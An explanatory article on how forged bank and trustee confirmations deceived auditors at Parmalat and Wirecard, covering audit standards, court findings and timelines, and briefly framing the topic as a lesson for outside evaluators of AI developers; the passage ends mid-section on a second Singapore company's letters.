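# Forged bank confirmations at Parmalat and Wirecard, and what they teach about auditing AI developers

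## Bank confirmations and the two companies

A bank confirmation is a bank's written answer to an auditor's question about the accounts and balances a company holds there. Auditors have asked for confirmations for more than a century, and the bank's figures usually match the company's. This check failed at Parmalat, an Italian food group that collapsed in December 2003, and at Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in June 2020. Their auditors accepted papers that appeared to confirm billions of euros in the bank, but the money did not exist. In both cases, the company had influenced how the papers reached the auditor. Outside evaluators of AI systems are often in a similar position, because much of what they learn about a system comes from its developer.

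### What an auditor does

Managers prepare a company's accounts. The auditor, an outside accountant, examines them and gives an opinion on whether they present the company's finances fairly. The American Institute of Accountants' *Statements on auditing procedure, no. 1-24* (1948) opens with a description of the job, written in October 1939, that still fits. The auditor goes through the records, obtains outside confirmation "in certain matters", and asks managers and staff to explain what the records leave unclear. The institute wrote that an auditor is not "an insurer or guarantor". He tests samples, since checking every transaction would cost most businesses far more than it could save them, and he relies on the integrity of the client's organisation until something makes him suspicious.

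A company's bank balance is a claim on the bank, and the bank keeps the record of how much it owes. The figure in the company's books is only an entry that its own staff made. So although cash looks like the easiest item to check, because nobody has to estimate it, the auditor needs evidence from outside the company. A bank statement from the company's files is some evidence, but the company has had every opportunity to alter it, so the auditor asks the bank to confirm the balance.

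This was settled practice early. In March 1917 the Federal Reserve Board's *A Tentative Proposal* set out instructions drafted by the accountants' institute, evidently with a thief inside the company in mind. The auditor had to collect a certificate from each bank himself, or have the bank post it straight to him, and then reconcile it with the cashbook, allowing for cheques the company had written but nobody had yet cashed. He also had to examine cash, bills and investments on the same day, so that a treasurer could not hide a shortfall in one by borrowing from another.

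### A confirmation, step by step

Suppose a company's books show €40 million at a bank in Singapore. The auditor first chooses which accounts to confirm and what to ask about them. A large balance in a place where the company does little visible business is an obvious choice.

The auditor should also get the bank's address from somewhere other than the client. Apparently, many auditors have thought this too trivial to bother with. Brian Fox, a former accountant, told Kahn (2020), in *If Ernst & Young auditors had done this one thing*, that in his auditing days "I never checked a mailing address or fax or an email". Nobody had told him to. Fox later founded a company that carries confirmations electronically between auditors and banks, so he has a commercial interest in making postal confirmations sound unsafe, but his account also reflects badly on his own past work.

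The client then has to give permission, because banks keep customers' accounts confidential. In Germany, according to IWW, a publisher for tax advisers and accountants, bank secrecy means that an authorised signatory must approve the request. The client is therefore always involved at one point, which is harmless as long as it only signs the permission and the auditor keeps control of the letter. If managers refuse to let the request go out, *External confirmations in an ISA audit*, a guide from the English accountancy institute ICAEW, tells auditors to ask why, look for evidence that the reason is valid, and reconsider the risk of fraud. An unreasonable refusal can affect the audit opinion.

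In a direct confirmation, the auditor sends the request to the bank and the bank replies to the auditor, without the client handling either letter. The auditor still has to check who signed the reply. Fox told Kahn that some frauds depend on an "inside man" at a real bank, who answers on real letterhead or from a real bank email address. This person rarely has the authority to confirm balances, so the fraudster has to make sure the auditor's letter reaches him.

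According to the University of Trieste's lecture notes *Le conferme esterne*, an auditor who gets no reply usually sends a second request, and a third if they think it necessary, then tests the balance another way. They might, for example, trace later payments out of the account. If a reply comes but the figures differ, auditors call the difference an "exception". Many exceptions are innocent, such as a transfer that left one account on 31 December and arrived in another on 2 January, but the auditor has to find out whether each one is.

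A genuine reply from the right person is good evidence that an account existed on a given date and held a given amount, but it may not show who owns the money or who else has a claim on it. The bank or another lender may have a lien on the money, which is a right to seize it if the company fails to pay a debt. The company may also have promised the cash to someone in a side agreement. If a trustee holds an account for a company's benefit, the bank can confirm the trustee's balance without knowing whose money it is. Auditors can close some of these gaps by asking about them. Fox's network, for instance, lets them ask about liabilities registered against the funds. But the bank usually won't know about a side agreement, however well the auditor words the letter.

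### McKesson and Robbins

Bank certificates were already standard in audits by 1917, as the instructions from that year show, but writing to a company's customers to confirm what they owed was optional. Those letters became standard after the fraud at the American drug company McKesson & Robbins came to light in December 1938. Accountants often trace the modern practice of confirmation as a whole to that scandal, although the bank certificates came earlier.

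The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, published its findings in December 1940 and reprinted them in *Accounting Series Releases* (1968). Of the roughly $87 million in assets reported at the end of 1937, about $19 million were fictitious, made up of $10 million of inventory, $9 million of customers' debts, and only $75,000 of cash in the bank. The president, F. Donald Coster, was really Philip Musica, who had convictions for commercial fraud. Three of his brothers helped him under other false names. They pretended to buy crude drugs from five Canadian suppliers and sell them abroad, with payments passing through a supposed Montreal banking firm, Manning & Company. One brother ran the dummy firms' offices and mailing addresses.

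The auditors, Price, Waterhouse & Co., testified that they received letters directly by post from the five suppliers, stating how much stock each held for McKesson, according to a confidential summary the American Institute of Accountants (1939) sent its members. The letters appear to have been forgeries. Direct delivery kept the client from intercepting the letters, but the auditors still got false answers because McKesson's president, Coster, controlled the replies. The foreign customers were mostly real firms that had done no such business with McKesson, and honest replies from a few of them could have exposed the fraud. The auditors suggested writing to customers, but Coster asked them not to, and they didn't.

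The 1937 audit took 21,000 hours, but by the SEC's account the auditors spent about 97 percent of their time on the parts of the business where there was no fraud. Price Waterhouse argued that no affordable audit could be expected to catch a conspiracy led by the company's own president. The commission disagreed. It also rejected the idea that more of the same checking would have helped, since the same staff would only have read more fictitious documents. The auditors needed proof, by "completely independent methods", that the agents and suppliers were what they claimed to be, and a confirmed balance at Manning & Company could not supply that proof.

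Since 1939, the American Institute of Accountants had already treated confirming debts directly with debtors as normal procedure wherever it was practicable and reasonable and the sums were significant.

### The rules in force during the two frauds

By the time of Parmalat and Wirecard, the relevant international rule was International Standard on Auditing 505 (ISA 505), on external confirmations. The version from the Wirecard years appears in *ISA 505 marked up to ISA (NZ) 505*, from New Zealand's standard-setter, the XRB. Under paragraph 7, an auditor using external confirmation procedures "shall maintain control over external confirmation requests". The Australian text from the AUASB, which follows the international one, lists what control includes. The auditor chooses whom to ask, makes sure that requests are "properly addressed", gives return details "for responses to be sent directly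 to the auditor", and sends the requests and any reminders.

The older ISA 505, in force until a rewritten version took effect at the end of 2009, had much the same content. The auditor "should maintain control" over choosing the recipients, preparing and sending the requests, and "the responses to those requests". "Should" marked binding requirements in the older standards, so the later change to "shall" is smaller than it looks. The purpose was to prevent anyone from intercepting and altering a letter. American auditors followed a standard with nearly identical wording. *The Trusted Professional*, the newspaper of New York's accountants, quotes the US audit regulator's explanation that control "means establishing direct communication between the intended recipient and the auditor".

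Italy's series of audit documents also used the number 505 for external confirmations. *Le conferme esterne*, a practitioners' guide from Fisco e Tasse, describes confirmations as written answers that the auditor receives directly from third parties independent of the company, and lists banks first among its examples. The guide is undated, so it is only indirect evidence of the wording Italian auditors worked from in early 2003. German auditors followed the standards of their own institute, the IDW, whose PS 302 covers third-party confirmations. IWW says that some German banks send incomplete confirmations or none, and that when a company has only a limited relationship with a bank, the auditor can check whether PS 302 allows the audit to proceed without a confirmation from that bank.

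Paragraph 7 starts with "when using", so it governs how an auditor confirms a balance but leaves open whether he confirms it at all. If he takes a document from the client instead, he hasn't mishandled a confirmation but has chosen weaker evidence, and the question is whether it was enough. *The Auditor's Responsibility for the Confirmation Process*, guidance from Australia's AUASB, says that even when the auditor keeps control of a confirmation, this "mitigates (but does not eliminate)" the risk of interception, alteration or fraud. Coster's suppliers would be a good example of the risk that remains.

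### Parmalat and Wirecard

Parmalat, a food company based near Parma, had about 36,000 employees and reported sales of roughly €7.6 billion for 2002. Deloitte & Touche audited the group's accounts, and Grant Thornton's Italian firm audited several subsidiaries, including Bonlat Financing Corporation in the Cayman Islands. On paper, Bonlat held €3.95 billion in cash and securities at Bank of America in New York. According to the SEC's complaint in *Parmalat Finanziaria S.p.A*, neither the account nor the assets existed, and Bonlat's auditors had relied on a forged confirmation. Parmalat also claimed to have bought back €2.9 billion of its own debt, which was still outstanding. The SEC converts the two sums to $4.9 billion and $3.6 billion, a total of $8.5 billion, which may be roughly where the $9 billion in Kahn's article comes from. Parmalat admitted the shortfall on 19 December 2003 and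 was insolvent before the year ended.

Wirecard, based in Aschheim outside Munich, issued cards and processed card and online payments for merchants. It reported revenue of about €2 billion for 2018, the year it replaced Commerzbank in the DAX, the index of Germany's thirty leading listed companies. Its auditor was Ernst & Young (EY). Much of its reported business was third-party acquiring, in which partner firms, mainly in Asia, supposedly processed payments where Wirecard had no licence, and Wirecard earned commission. A trustee supposedly held the cash from this business for Wirecard in trust accounts (also called escrow accounts). On 18 June 2020 Wirecard admitted that EY could not find sufficient evidence for €1.9 billion of this cash, about a quarter of the group's balance sheet. The AfD's *Sondervotum Wirecard* (2023), a partisan dissenting report from the parliamentary inquiry, records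 this admission, which nobody disputes. Wirecard filed for insolvency a week later.

A stronger warning came in April 2020, when the accounting firm KPMG delivered a special report on Wirecard. In *Rede zum Fall Wirecard am 02.07.2020*, the member of parliament Hauer (2020) told the Bundestag that anyone could read on page 16 of the report that about €1 billion was missing from the trust accounts. This overstated KPMG's finding. KPMG had been unable to verify the money but had not shown that it was missing, and Wirecard survived for almost two months while this question remained open.

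| Date | Company | Event |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2002 | Parmalat | Bonlat's books show €3.95 billion at Bank of America |
| August to November 2003 | Parmalat | The company offers $100 million of notes to US investors; the offering fails after auditors question some accounts |
| 9 December 2003 | Parmalat | By the SEC's account, executives tell a New York advisory firm that the cash is not there |
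| 19 December 2003 | Parmalat | The company admits the overstatement; insolvency follows within days |
| April 2015 | Wirecard | The *Financial Times* begins its series "House of Wirecard" |
| September 2018 | Wirecard | The company enters the DAX; its shares trade above €190 |
| 27 April 2020 | Wirecard | KPMG delivers its special report |
| 18 June 2020 | Wirecard | The company admits that EY lacks evidence for €1.9 billion |
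| 25 June 2020 | Wirecard | The company files for insolvency |

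## Parmalat: how a forged letter reached the auditors

A company that invents a sale also has to account for the money. The bookkeeper first records that the customer owes for the goods. Real customers usually pay within a few months, so a debt that stays on the books for years makes an auditor suspicious, and he may write to the customer. Recording a fake payment removes the debt, but the books then show the money in a bank account, and the company has to prove that the account exists. Parmalat's fictitious sales led to this problem at Bonlat, its finance subsidiary in the Cayman Islands.

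### Bonlat and the Cuban milk

One of these sales was a shipment of powdered milk to Cuba. Lewis Kaplan, the federal judge in New York who heard the American suits against Parmalat's auditors and banks, summarised investors' allegations about it in *In re Parmalat Securities Litigation* (Kaplan, 2009). Insiders at Parmalat and at Grant Thornton's Italian firm allegedly made up a sale of 300,000 tons for $620 million. Under a real Cuban contract, a Chilean subsidiary of Parmalat had agreed to supply about $700,000 worth of powdered milk a month, or 7,000 to 8,000 tons a year. The fictitious sale therefore came to about forty years of real deliveries at nearly twice the price per ton, which would have given an auditor who compared the two contracts reason to question it.

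*Bondi v. Grant Thornton International* (Kaplan, 2009) records that Bonlat claimed to have made the Cuban sale. The plaintiff, Enrico Bondi, took over Parmalat in December 2003 and later sued the auditors on its behalf. He did not dispute that the sale was fictitious, and he attributed Bonlat's supposed account at Bank of America to deals of this kind.

Parmalat also used fake sales to raise cash. As the investors described it, Parmalat invoiced an offshore shell company, usually Bonlat after 1999, for a debt that did not exist. It then sold the right to collect that debt to a bank for cash. The shell had no money, so Parmalat lent it enough to pay the bank and booked the loan as an investment in a subsidiary. At the end of the accounting period, Parmalat moved the claim and the matching debt to a company outside the consolidated accounts. The group's books then showed money due from that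 company as an asset, in place of what was really a bank loan. Kaplan called the result "something akin to a Ponzi scheme", since Parmalat used new loans to service old ones.

The invented balance made up nearly two-fifths of Parmalat's reported assets, and was supposedly held at one bank in the name of one subsidiary, Bonlat. *Financial Scandals and the Role of Private Enforcement* (Ferrarini and Giudici, 2005) gives the group's reported assets at the end of 2002 as €10 billion. Bonlat's parent, another Cayman company called Parmalat Capital Finance, also showed $6.9 billion due from Bonlat in its accounts, according to its complaint against Grant Thornton.

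### Two auditors

Italian law required Parmalat to change its auditor in 1999. Grant Thornton's Italian firm had been the main auditor since 1995, and the people running the fraud worried that a new auditor would discover it. According to Kaplan's summary, they moved the fictitious transactions into Bonlat, a new company that Grant Thornton would continue to audit. This account of the move comes from Fausto Tonna, Parmalat's finance chief for most of the fraud, who gave it to the Italian authorities on 23 December 2003. Bondi dated Bonlat's incorporation to 1998, so the insiders had probably expected the change of auditor.

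Deloitte's Italian firm then became the group auditor, which signs the accounts of the whole group. Grant Thornton stayed on as a component auditor, examining individual subsidiaries, and Deloitte relied on its work. This is normal in a group of more than 200 companies, but at Parmalat the component auditor was responsible for the group's biggest bank balance. *Parmalat*, an early 2004 article in the trade publication CFO, put Grant Thornton's share at up to 49 percent of the group's assets. According to unnamed auditors cited in the article, Deloitte had not checked Bonlat's accounts at Bank of America. Deloitte declined to comment.

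If those auditors were right, Deloitte's signature added no evidence that the money existed, because Deloitte relied on Grant Thornton's opinion of Bonlat, which was itself based on a letter. Di Staso (2004), in *Il caso Parmalat*, describes the companies Grant Thornton audited as outside the consolidated accounts. This can't be right for Bonlat, because the SEC traced the fictitious assets from Bonlat's books into the consolidated statements for 2002, and from there into the half-year figures that American investors received in 2003.

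The rotation rule brought in a new auditor for the group as a whole, as intended, but not for the subsidiary where the insiders had put the fraud.

### The letter of 6 March 2003

American Banker's *A Banker's Roadmap to the Parmalat Scandal*, from January 2004, gives the fullest early account of the letter. Bonlat told Grant Thornton that it had three accounts at Bank of America and authorised the auditors to verify them. Grant Thornton reportedly prepared a request. Three months later a reply surfaced on Bank of America stationery, dated 6 March 2003, confirming the accounts. It was signed in the name of Agnes Belgrave, who worked at the New York office that had supposedly received the request, but she said she had never signed it. The bank said that it had never received a request and that the accounts had never existed.

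The forgery seems to have taken little equipment. Just Food's *Italy Parmalat reported to be heading for bankruptcy*, citing the newspaper *Il Sole 24 Ore*, reported that the company appeared to have used a scanner to reproduce the bank's logo. Italian prosecutors confirmed that a scanner was used, according to The CFO, and a Parmalat executive described orders to take a hammer to a computer containing a bogus Bank of America logo. Bondi alleged that the forger worked in Parmalat's finance department.

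Bank of America was one of Parmalat's lenders, so Parmalat presumably had genuine letters from the bank to copy. In *Food Holdings Limited et al v. Bank of America Corporation et al*, Judge Kaplan of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York counted $665 million of loans in ten transactions between 1994 and 2003. A letter from the bank would therefore have looked unremarkable in an auditor's file. It should also have been easy to check, because the bank's Milan branch had officers who assessed Parmalat's creditworthiness, and Grant Thornton had an office in the same city.

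American Banker found it unclear whether Grant Thornton had mailed the request itself or let Bonlat mail it, and the later court documents don't settle the question. Bondi alleged, as Kaplan reports it, that Grant Thornton's Italian firm accepted the reply "directly from Parmalat". Italy's supreme court, the Corte di Cassazione, wrote in *Cassazione Penale, sez. V, 20 luglio 2011, n. 28932* (2011) that this letter was false and that the certification of Bonlat's 2002 accounts rested on it, but its account of the collapse doesn't cover who mailed the request. The bank's statement that no request ever arrived makes it somewhat more likely that Parmalat handled the mailing. But the bank would also have received nothing if Grant Thornton had mailed the request to a false address supplied by its client.

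The auditor had to control the replies as well as the requests, so if Grant Thornton took the reply from Parmalat's hands, it was no longer a direct confirmation, no matter who had posted the request. Bondi's version is still only an allegation. No trial tested it in his American suit, because Grant Thornton's Italian firm never answered his complaint. Accountancy Age's *Auditor caught up in Parmalat black hole* reports only that Grant Thornton "obtained" the document during its audit, without explaining how. Even if the letter came by post from New York, a careful forger could have sent it.

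The three-month wait was itself a warning, yet American Banker mentions no second request. If Grant Thornton had looked up the bank's address itself and sent a reminder there, it would have reached people who had no record of the accounts. To keep the fraud hidden, someone would then have had to intercept a letter inside a real bank, which is much harder than forging one with a scanned logo.

All of this assumes that Grant Thornton wanted a true answer. The firm claimed that Parmalat had duped it. Bondi and the investors alleged that its Italian auditors had helped to design the scheme, and an Italian court later sentenced one of the partners. If those auditors knew the truth, they needed the letter only for the file, in case Deloitte or a regulator asked what the opinion on Bonlat was based on. In that case, better control of the post would have achieved little, since the auditor in charge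 of it was part of the fraud. To get a true answer, Deloitte would have had to write to the bank directly.

### Three accounts, €3.95 billion

The forged letter listed a demand deposit of $336 million and two securities deposits, one of $849 million and one of $3.54 billion, for a total of roughly $4.7 billion. Only the demand deposit, about 7 percent of the total, was cash in the everyday sense. Bonlat's books showed €3.95 billion, which the SEC and Kaplan convert to $4.9 billion.

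Most of the confusion comes from the exchange rate, which changed a lot during 2003. Storelli, in *Corporate Governance Failures*, uses the rate for 9 December 2003, when a dollar bought about €0.82. At that rate the three accounts total €3.86 billion, within about 2 percent of the figure in the books. But the letter was supposed to confirm balances at 31 December 2002, when a dollar bought about €0.95. At that rate the same dollars would have been worth €4.5 billion, over half a billion euros more than Bonlat claimed to have.

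Someone probably converted the amounts from euros into dollars for the press at a late-2003 rate. l'Unità (2003) reported that the document attested to securities and cash of about €3.95 billion at the end of 2002, which comes to $4.9 billion at about $1.24 to the euro, roughly the rate when the scandal broke. If the letter did list those dollar amounts, it disagreed with Bonlat's books by more than €500 million and Grant Thornton accepted it anyway. That would be worse, but the court documents contain no evidence of it.

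### Too much cash

Investors had doubts about Parmalat before the date on the forged letter. On 26 February 2003 the company announced a new bond issue for institutional investors. According to the Corte di Cassazione, many of them could not see why a group that claimed about €3.2 billion in cash needed to borrow more. Parmalat withdrew the issue the next day. The forged letter is dated a week later, and on 28 March the board saw the 2002 accounts, which included Bonlat's supposed balance.

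When Consob, the Italian markets regulator, started asking about the cash, Parmalat answered that the money supported its expansion and could earn more in the market than the bonds cost in interest, according to Di Staso. Philip Middleton, a banking specialist at Ernst & Young, went through the numbers for The CFO after the collapse. Parmalat was supposedly earning €75 million a year on €3.9 billion of deposits, or about 1.9 percent, while paying €400 million in interest on its debt. The 2002 accounts showed about €7 billion of debt, so it was paying more than 5 percent. The company's explanation was therefore wrong on its own figures, and finding that out did not require a letter from a bank.

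Middleton had hindsight, but the investors who refused the bonds in February had much the same worry. Ferrarini and Giudici argue that the market had signalled trouble before Consob began to investigate, and they use this to warn against relying on public supervision alone. The warning seems fair, although the investors' suspicion didn't expose the fraud either. Parmalat went on selling bonds that summer, and its shares recovered.

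Consob sought explanations in July, kept investigating through August, and heard from the directors and both audit firms. On 22 September it demanded documents about the money at Bank of America. It also asked how Parmalat valued its stake in an obscure investment fund called Epicurum.

### Epicurum

Bonlat had supposedly invested more than €490 million in Epicurum, a Cayman Islands fund with a nominal capital of $50,000. According to Di Staso, Consob's questions brought this investment to light in October, and it drew attention to how much of the group's finances ran through Bonlat. Bondi alleged that Parmalat and one of its lawyers had set up the company behind the investment, and that Grant Thornton had accepted it without question.

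Deloitte, however, declined in October to vouch for the value of the fund and refused to approve a gain on a related derivatives contract, according to The CFO. It had already qualified the accounts of a Luxembourg subsidiary (signed them with a stated reservation) for three years up to 2001, because it doubted the value of a stake in Parmalat's business in Paraguay.

Deloitte did challenge figures from the offshore companies when the value depended on an estimate. The supposed money at Bank of America was about eight times as large as the stake in Epicurum, but it came with a confirmation and another firm's opinion, and it apparently got much less attention. Auditors naturally direct their doubts at assets that are hard to value, so they are less likely to question a forged bank balance, whose value seems clear.

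Parmalat tried to quiet the doubts by promising to cash in its stake in the fund. It planned to use the money to repay a €150 million bond due on 8 December. The fund asked for more time, and on 9 December the board announced that it could not get the money out. Parmalat repaid the bond several days late and needed help from banks, even though it supposedly had billions in New York.

On 8 December Parmalat's founder and chairman, Calisto Tanzi, privately confessed to Luciano Silingardi, a friend who held office in the group, that there was no money in Epicurum and no other available cash. Silingardi resigned the next day. According to the Corte di Cassazione, Tanzi met the chairman of Consob on 10 December and reassured him again.

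### The bank's answer

Through most of 2003, Consob questioned Parmalat and its auditors, so the answers came from people who had either forged the evidence or relied on it. In the end, by Storelli's account, Consob pressed Grant Thornton to ask Bank of America, which was said to hold the money. Grant Thornton had supposedly asked the bank much the same question a year earlier, but this time the question reached the bank. The bank replied with a three-line fax. According to Accountancy Age, it told Grant Thornton that it had "no current account relationship" with Bonlat and that the document of 6 March was false.

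Accounts differ on the date of the bank's denial. Storelli puts the fax on 9 December. Taipei Times (2003), reporting that same week, gives Parmalat's account that the bank told Grant Thornton on Wednesday 17 December. The Corte di Cassazione gives 19 December in one passage and 17 December in another. It also says the bank's message led Consob to summon Tanzi, but it dates their meeting to 10 December, before either of those dates. The judgment's details need some care, since it also gives the missing sum as €3,950,000, which is three zeros short. The CFO puts the denial as early as November but names no source, and the timeline in the same article gives 19 December.

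The best-supported date for the fax's arrival is 17 December. Parmalat gave that date publicly within two days, when the bank and Grant Thornton could easily have contradicted it. Grant Thornton also said it informed Consob and the prosecutors immediately. If the fax arrived on 9 December, either the auditor's statement was untrue or the authorities knew for ten days before the public did. The 19 December date is probably just the day the news came out.

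The bank may have known slightly earlier. NBC News' *Bank of America aware of Parmalat's woes* cites a single anonymous source who said the bank's representative in Italy learned from the New York office on 12 December that the account did not exist. This does not conflict with a formal reply five days later. Perhaps Grant Thornton sent its query around 9 December, the New York office searched its records by the 12th, and the fax went out on the 17th. This guess fits most of the dates, but not the claim about November.

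When Parmalat made the news public on 19 December, its shares fell 66 percent, and some of its bonds dropped to a quarter of their face value. The following month, PricewaterhouseCoopers examined the group's finances and reported net debt of about $17.5 billion, most of it previously undisclosed, and earnings only a fifth of what Parmalat had claimed.

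## Wirecard: the trustee's letters and the Singapore accounts, 2015 to 2018

Like Parmalat, Wirecard had to show where it kept the cash from business it had apparently never done. Parmalat claimed that its nonexistent cash was at a real bank in a subsidiary's name, so one honest reply from the bank was enough to end the fraud. Wirecard told its auditors that its cash was in accounts that belonged to someone else.

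### Third-party acquiring

When a shopper pays by card, a firm called an acquirer collects the money through the card network and passes it to the merchant, less a fee. Acquirers need licences, and Wirecard said this was why it relied on partner firms in much of Asia. This third-party acquiring accounted for half of Wirecard's reported revenue and all of its reported profits, according to *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in 'dynamite' report*, a Financial Times article republished by The Irish Times. Wirecard's insolvency administrator later found that this third-party business probably did not exist.

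The Irish Times' *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years* reports the former managers' explanation that Wirecard used the trust accounts to settle transactions with its partners. Such an arrangement could make sense, because a cardholder can dispute a payment long after making it, and if the merchant has gone bankrupt by then, the acquirer may have to bear the loss. Two firms that share this risk might want a neutral party to hold some money in reserve. But a company can normally spend its profits at some point, and Wirecard's supposed trust money only grew, from about €150 million at the end of 2015 to €1.9 billion by June 2020. Martin Wambach, an auditor who examined EY's work for the German parliament, pointed out that the reported revenue from the partners had never brought in any cash.

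The arrangement also made the cash harder to audit, because a trustee's bank may not know whose money it is holding. An auditor therefore needs the trustee to confirm how much of the money belongs to the company, and the bank to confirm whether the trustee has it. The bank could still have disproved Wirecard's claim from the account balances alone, since a trustee can't hold €150 million for a client in accounts that contain less.

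### Citadelle and its clients

The trustee was Citadelle Corporate Services, a small Singapore firm that did accounting and company paperwork. R. Shanmugaratnam was its director and, from September 2014, its only shareholder. He ran the firm and had access to its accounts at Oversea-Chinese Banking Corporation (OCBC), a large Singapore bank, according to PTI's *Indian-origin Singaporean, Briton deny charges of fraud*.

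Citadelle handled the paperwork for thirty companies belonging to James Henry O'Sullivan, a British businessman, including Senjo Group and Senjo Payment. Senjo was one of the partners that supposedly processed payments for Wirecard. Alkhatib (2025), in *2 men convicted of falsifying accounts linked to collapsed payments company Wirecard*, reports from Singapore court documents that O'Sullivan was a long-time friend and business partner of Jan Marsalek, Wirecard's chief operating officer. O'Sullivan introduced Marsalek to Shanmugaratnam before July 2015. Shanmugaratnam said Marsalek asked him to act as escrow agent between Wirecard's companies and O'Sullivan's.

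On paper, Senjo and other partners earned commission for Wirecard and paid it to Citadelle, which held it at OCBC and told EY the balance. But Marsalek and Oliver Bellenhaus, the head of Wirecard's Dubai subsidiary Cardsystems Middle East, told Citadelle what to tell EY.

EY could collect one confirmation from a partner and another from the trustee, and the two would agree. In Senjo's case, that agreement was very weak evidence, because Senjo's owner was the trustee's client and a friend of Wirecard's chief operating officer.

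A person briefed on the matter told the Financial Times that Citadelle had no escrow account at OCBC and that Wirecard had no banking relationship there. In a civil judgment on Wirecard's accounts, Munich Regional Court I (2022) mentions that Senjo deposited a total of 49,378.30 Singapore dollars into an OCBC account between September 2016 and April 2020, with Citadelle invoices given as the purpose of some deposits. At around 1,100 dollars a month, the deposits look like ordinary fees for company paperwork, and they are more believable as the business between Senjo and Citadelle than the hundreds of millions in the letters.

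### The trustee's first answer

EY came close to the truth at its first attempt. On 23 February 2016 it asked Citadelle to confirm every balance that Wirecard and its subsidiaries had there on 31 December 2015, and in March it wrote again to ask for a breakdown by company. In late March Shanmugaratnam replied in writing that at the end of 2015 "there was no monies of Wirecard AG or any of its subsidiaries" in Citadelle's accounts, according to The Irish Times, which calls him "Shan Rajaratnam".

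This was true. The auditor had written to the supposed holder of the money and received an honest answer, apparently because the people in Singapore, Dubai and Munich had not coordinated their story.

EY emailed Wirecard about the contradiction on 29 March, asking it to "clarify the matter". Stephan von Erffa, Wirecard's head of accounting, replied that the trustee had meant only "direct cash", not "trustee cash". He added that EY would "surely" receive a second confirmation, since Citadelle's people "always work on this in two departments". The second confirmation, for the full €150 million, came the same day.

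It was a poor explanation. A senior employee in Wirecard's own finance department later told prosecutors that they did not know what "direct cash" meant. The story about two departments doesn't work either, because the man who now confirmed holding the money had just denied it. EY had also asked plainly about Wirecard's money, and a trustee holding €150 million of it could hardly answer that there was none.

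Auditors often ask a client about a reply that doesn't match the books, and small firms do make mistakes on these forms, so EY may have thought this was a mistake too. But the reply differed from the books by the entire balance. EY could have called Shanmugaratnam before Wirecard knew what he had written, and asked him for a year-end statement straight from OCBC. By going to Wirecard first, it alerted the people who had a reason to change the answer. Von Erffa had confidently predicted a corrected letter, and EY should have been more suspicious when it arrived within hours.

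The evidence for this episode is mixed. Prosecutors presented EY's email of 29 March at the criminal trial in Munich. The Financial Times saw leaked copies of EY's requests to Citadelle, the trustee's reply and von Erffa's email. The account of how the company reacted comes from Bellenhaus, who told the Munich judges that the trustee's first reply "caused a lot of action". He was on trial for the fraud and had become the prosecution's chief witness, so he had an interest in describing what his colleagues did. EY and von Erffa's lawyer declined to comment to the newspaper.

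Accounts differ on who received the correction. The Financial Times describes an email from Citadelle to Wirecard, while the Singapore prosecutors said that Shanmugaratnam emailed three letters to EY that day and that EY's German firm acknowledged them. He may have done both. The prosecutors' account is better supported because it includes EY's acknowledgement.

### How Citadelle produced its letters

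A court in Singapore has examined the letters in much more detail. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Two Individuals Convicted And Sentenced For Falsification Of Accounts* (2026), Shanmugaratnam and O'Sullivan stood trial together for 26 days between July 2023 and February 2025. Shanmugaratnam faced 13 charges for 13 letters issued between March 2016 and April 2018, and O'Sullivan faced five charges of instigating five of them.

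The police put the sum in the letters at over €1.1 billion, while the Straits Times puts it at "nearly" €1.1 billion. The figure appears to be the total of the balances in all thirteen letters, which covered different dates in three financial years, so it does not mean that Citadelle ever claimed to hold this much at once. PTI reports that the individual sums ranged from €20 million to €328 million.

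Shanmugaratnam emailed the first three letters to EY on 29 March 2016. Earlier that month Marsalek had sent him draft wording, which Shanmugaratnam put on Citadelle's letterhead. Each letter concerned a different escrow account, with a supposed balance between €30 million and a little over €66 million.

Two months later, on 23 May, Bellenhaus asked from Dubai for a letter confirming that Citadelle held a further €41.5 million on 31 March 2016. He supplied the text, which was addressed to Wirecard's British and Irish subsidiary. The Edge Singapore reports a second charge over a letter from the same month, for €30.4 million. Shanmugaratnam emailed the May letters back to Bellenhaus, so any that reached an auditor probably did so through Wirecard.

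Five more letters followed in March 2017. The prosecutors said that this time O'Sullivan passed on the instructions from Marsalek and Bellenhaus by email and Telegram. There were three other letters, and the last of the thirteen dates from April 2018.

The March 2016 letters most clearly show that a confirmation can be false even when it comes directly to the auditor. EY chose the recipient, wrote to him and received his answer by email. Marsalek had already written that answer, so nobody at Wirecard had to intercept it. Direct delivery had also failed at McKesson & Robbins, where the company's president controlled the replies.

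Shanmugaratnam denied that he had meant to defraud anyone and said he had known nothing of a criminal scheme at Wirecard, but he did not dispute that he knew the letters were false or that people outside Citadelle had asked for them. District Judge Kow Keng Siong convicted him on 22 September 2025. The court found that he had intended to deceive Wirecard, its subsidiaries or its auditors, and that he had acted to keep his business relationship with O'Sullivan, Marsalek and Bellenhaus. Wirecard could be deceived even though its own chief operating officer drafted the text, because in law a company is a separate person from its managers, and many people inside it relied on the accounts.

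O'Sullivan claimed that somebody had hacked his email and Telegram accounts and sent the messages in his name. The court still found that he had instigated the five letters.

On 6 January 2026 Shanmugaratnam received ten years in prison and O'Sullivan six and a half. Singapore Law Watch's *Prosecution calls for up to 10 years’ jail for S’porean* reports that prosecutors had sought eight and a half to ten years for Shanmugaratnam and six to seven for O'Sullivan, so the trustee received the longest sentence they had requested for him. Prosecutors then withdrew the remaining charges, one against Shanmugaratnam and two against O'Sullivan, and The Straits Times' *Remaining charges withdrawn for 2 men sentenced to jail* reports that a judge granted a discharge amounting to an acquittal on all three. Older accounts that mention fourteen false letters therefore include one that no court has found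 false.

Both men said they would appeal. O'Sullivan was out on bail until 11 March 2026, when a judge revoked it. The Straits Times' *Briton sentenced to jail in January over Wirecard-linked offences has bail revoked* reports that police had found images of two passports on his phone, one from Vanuatu, along with research into places to stay there. His appeal was still pending then. If it succeeds, it could change the account of who passed on the instructions in 2017, but probably not the finding that the letters were false, which their author never denied.

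### Money that really had been there

A second Singapore company, Strategic Corporate Investments, also issued letters, and some of the money they described had existed. O'Sullivan was the company's beneficial owner. Its sole director was Shanmugaratnam's brother Thilagaratnam, who had agreed to take the post for $500 a month on the understanding that he would not help run the business.

According to the Singapore Police Force's *Director Convicted And Jailed Four Weeks For Failing To Use Reasonable Diligence* (2024), Strategic's bank account received €54,718,880.76 from Wirecard between December 2014 and September 2015. The money then went to various other parties. From March 2016 to April 2018, after Wirecard's auditors had asked how much Strategic was holding for Wirecard, Shanmugaratnam prepared seven letters and his brother signed them. The letters gave balances from €29,940,119.76 to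 €54,718,880.76.

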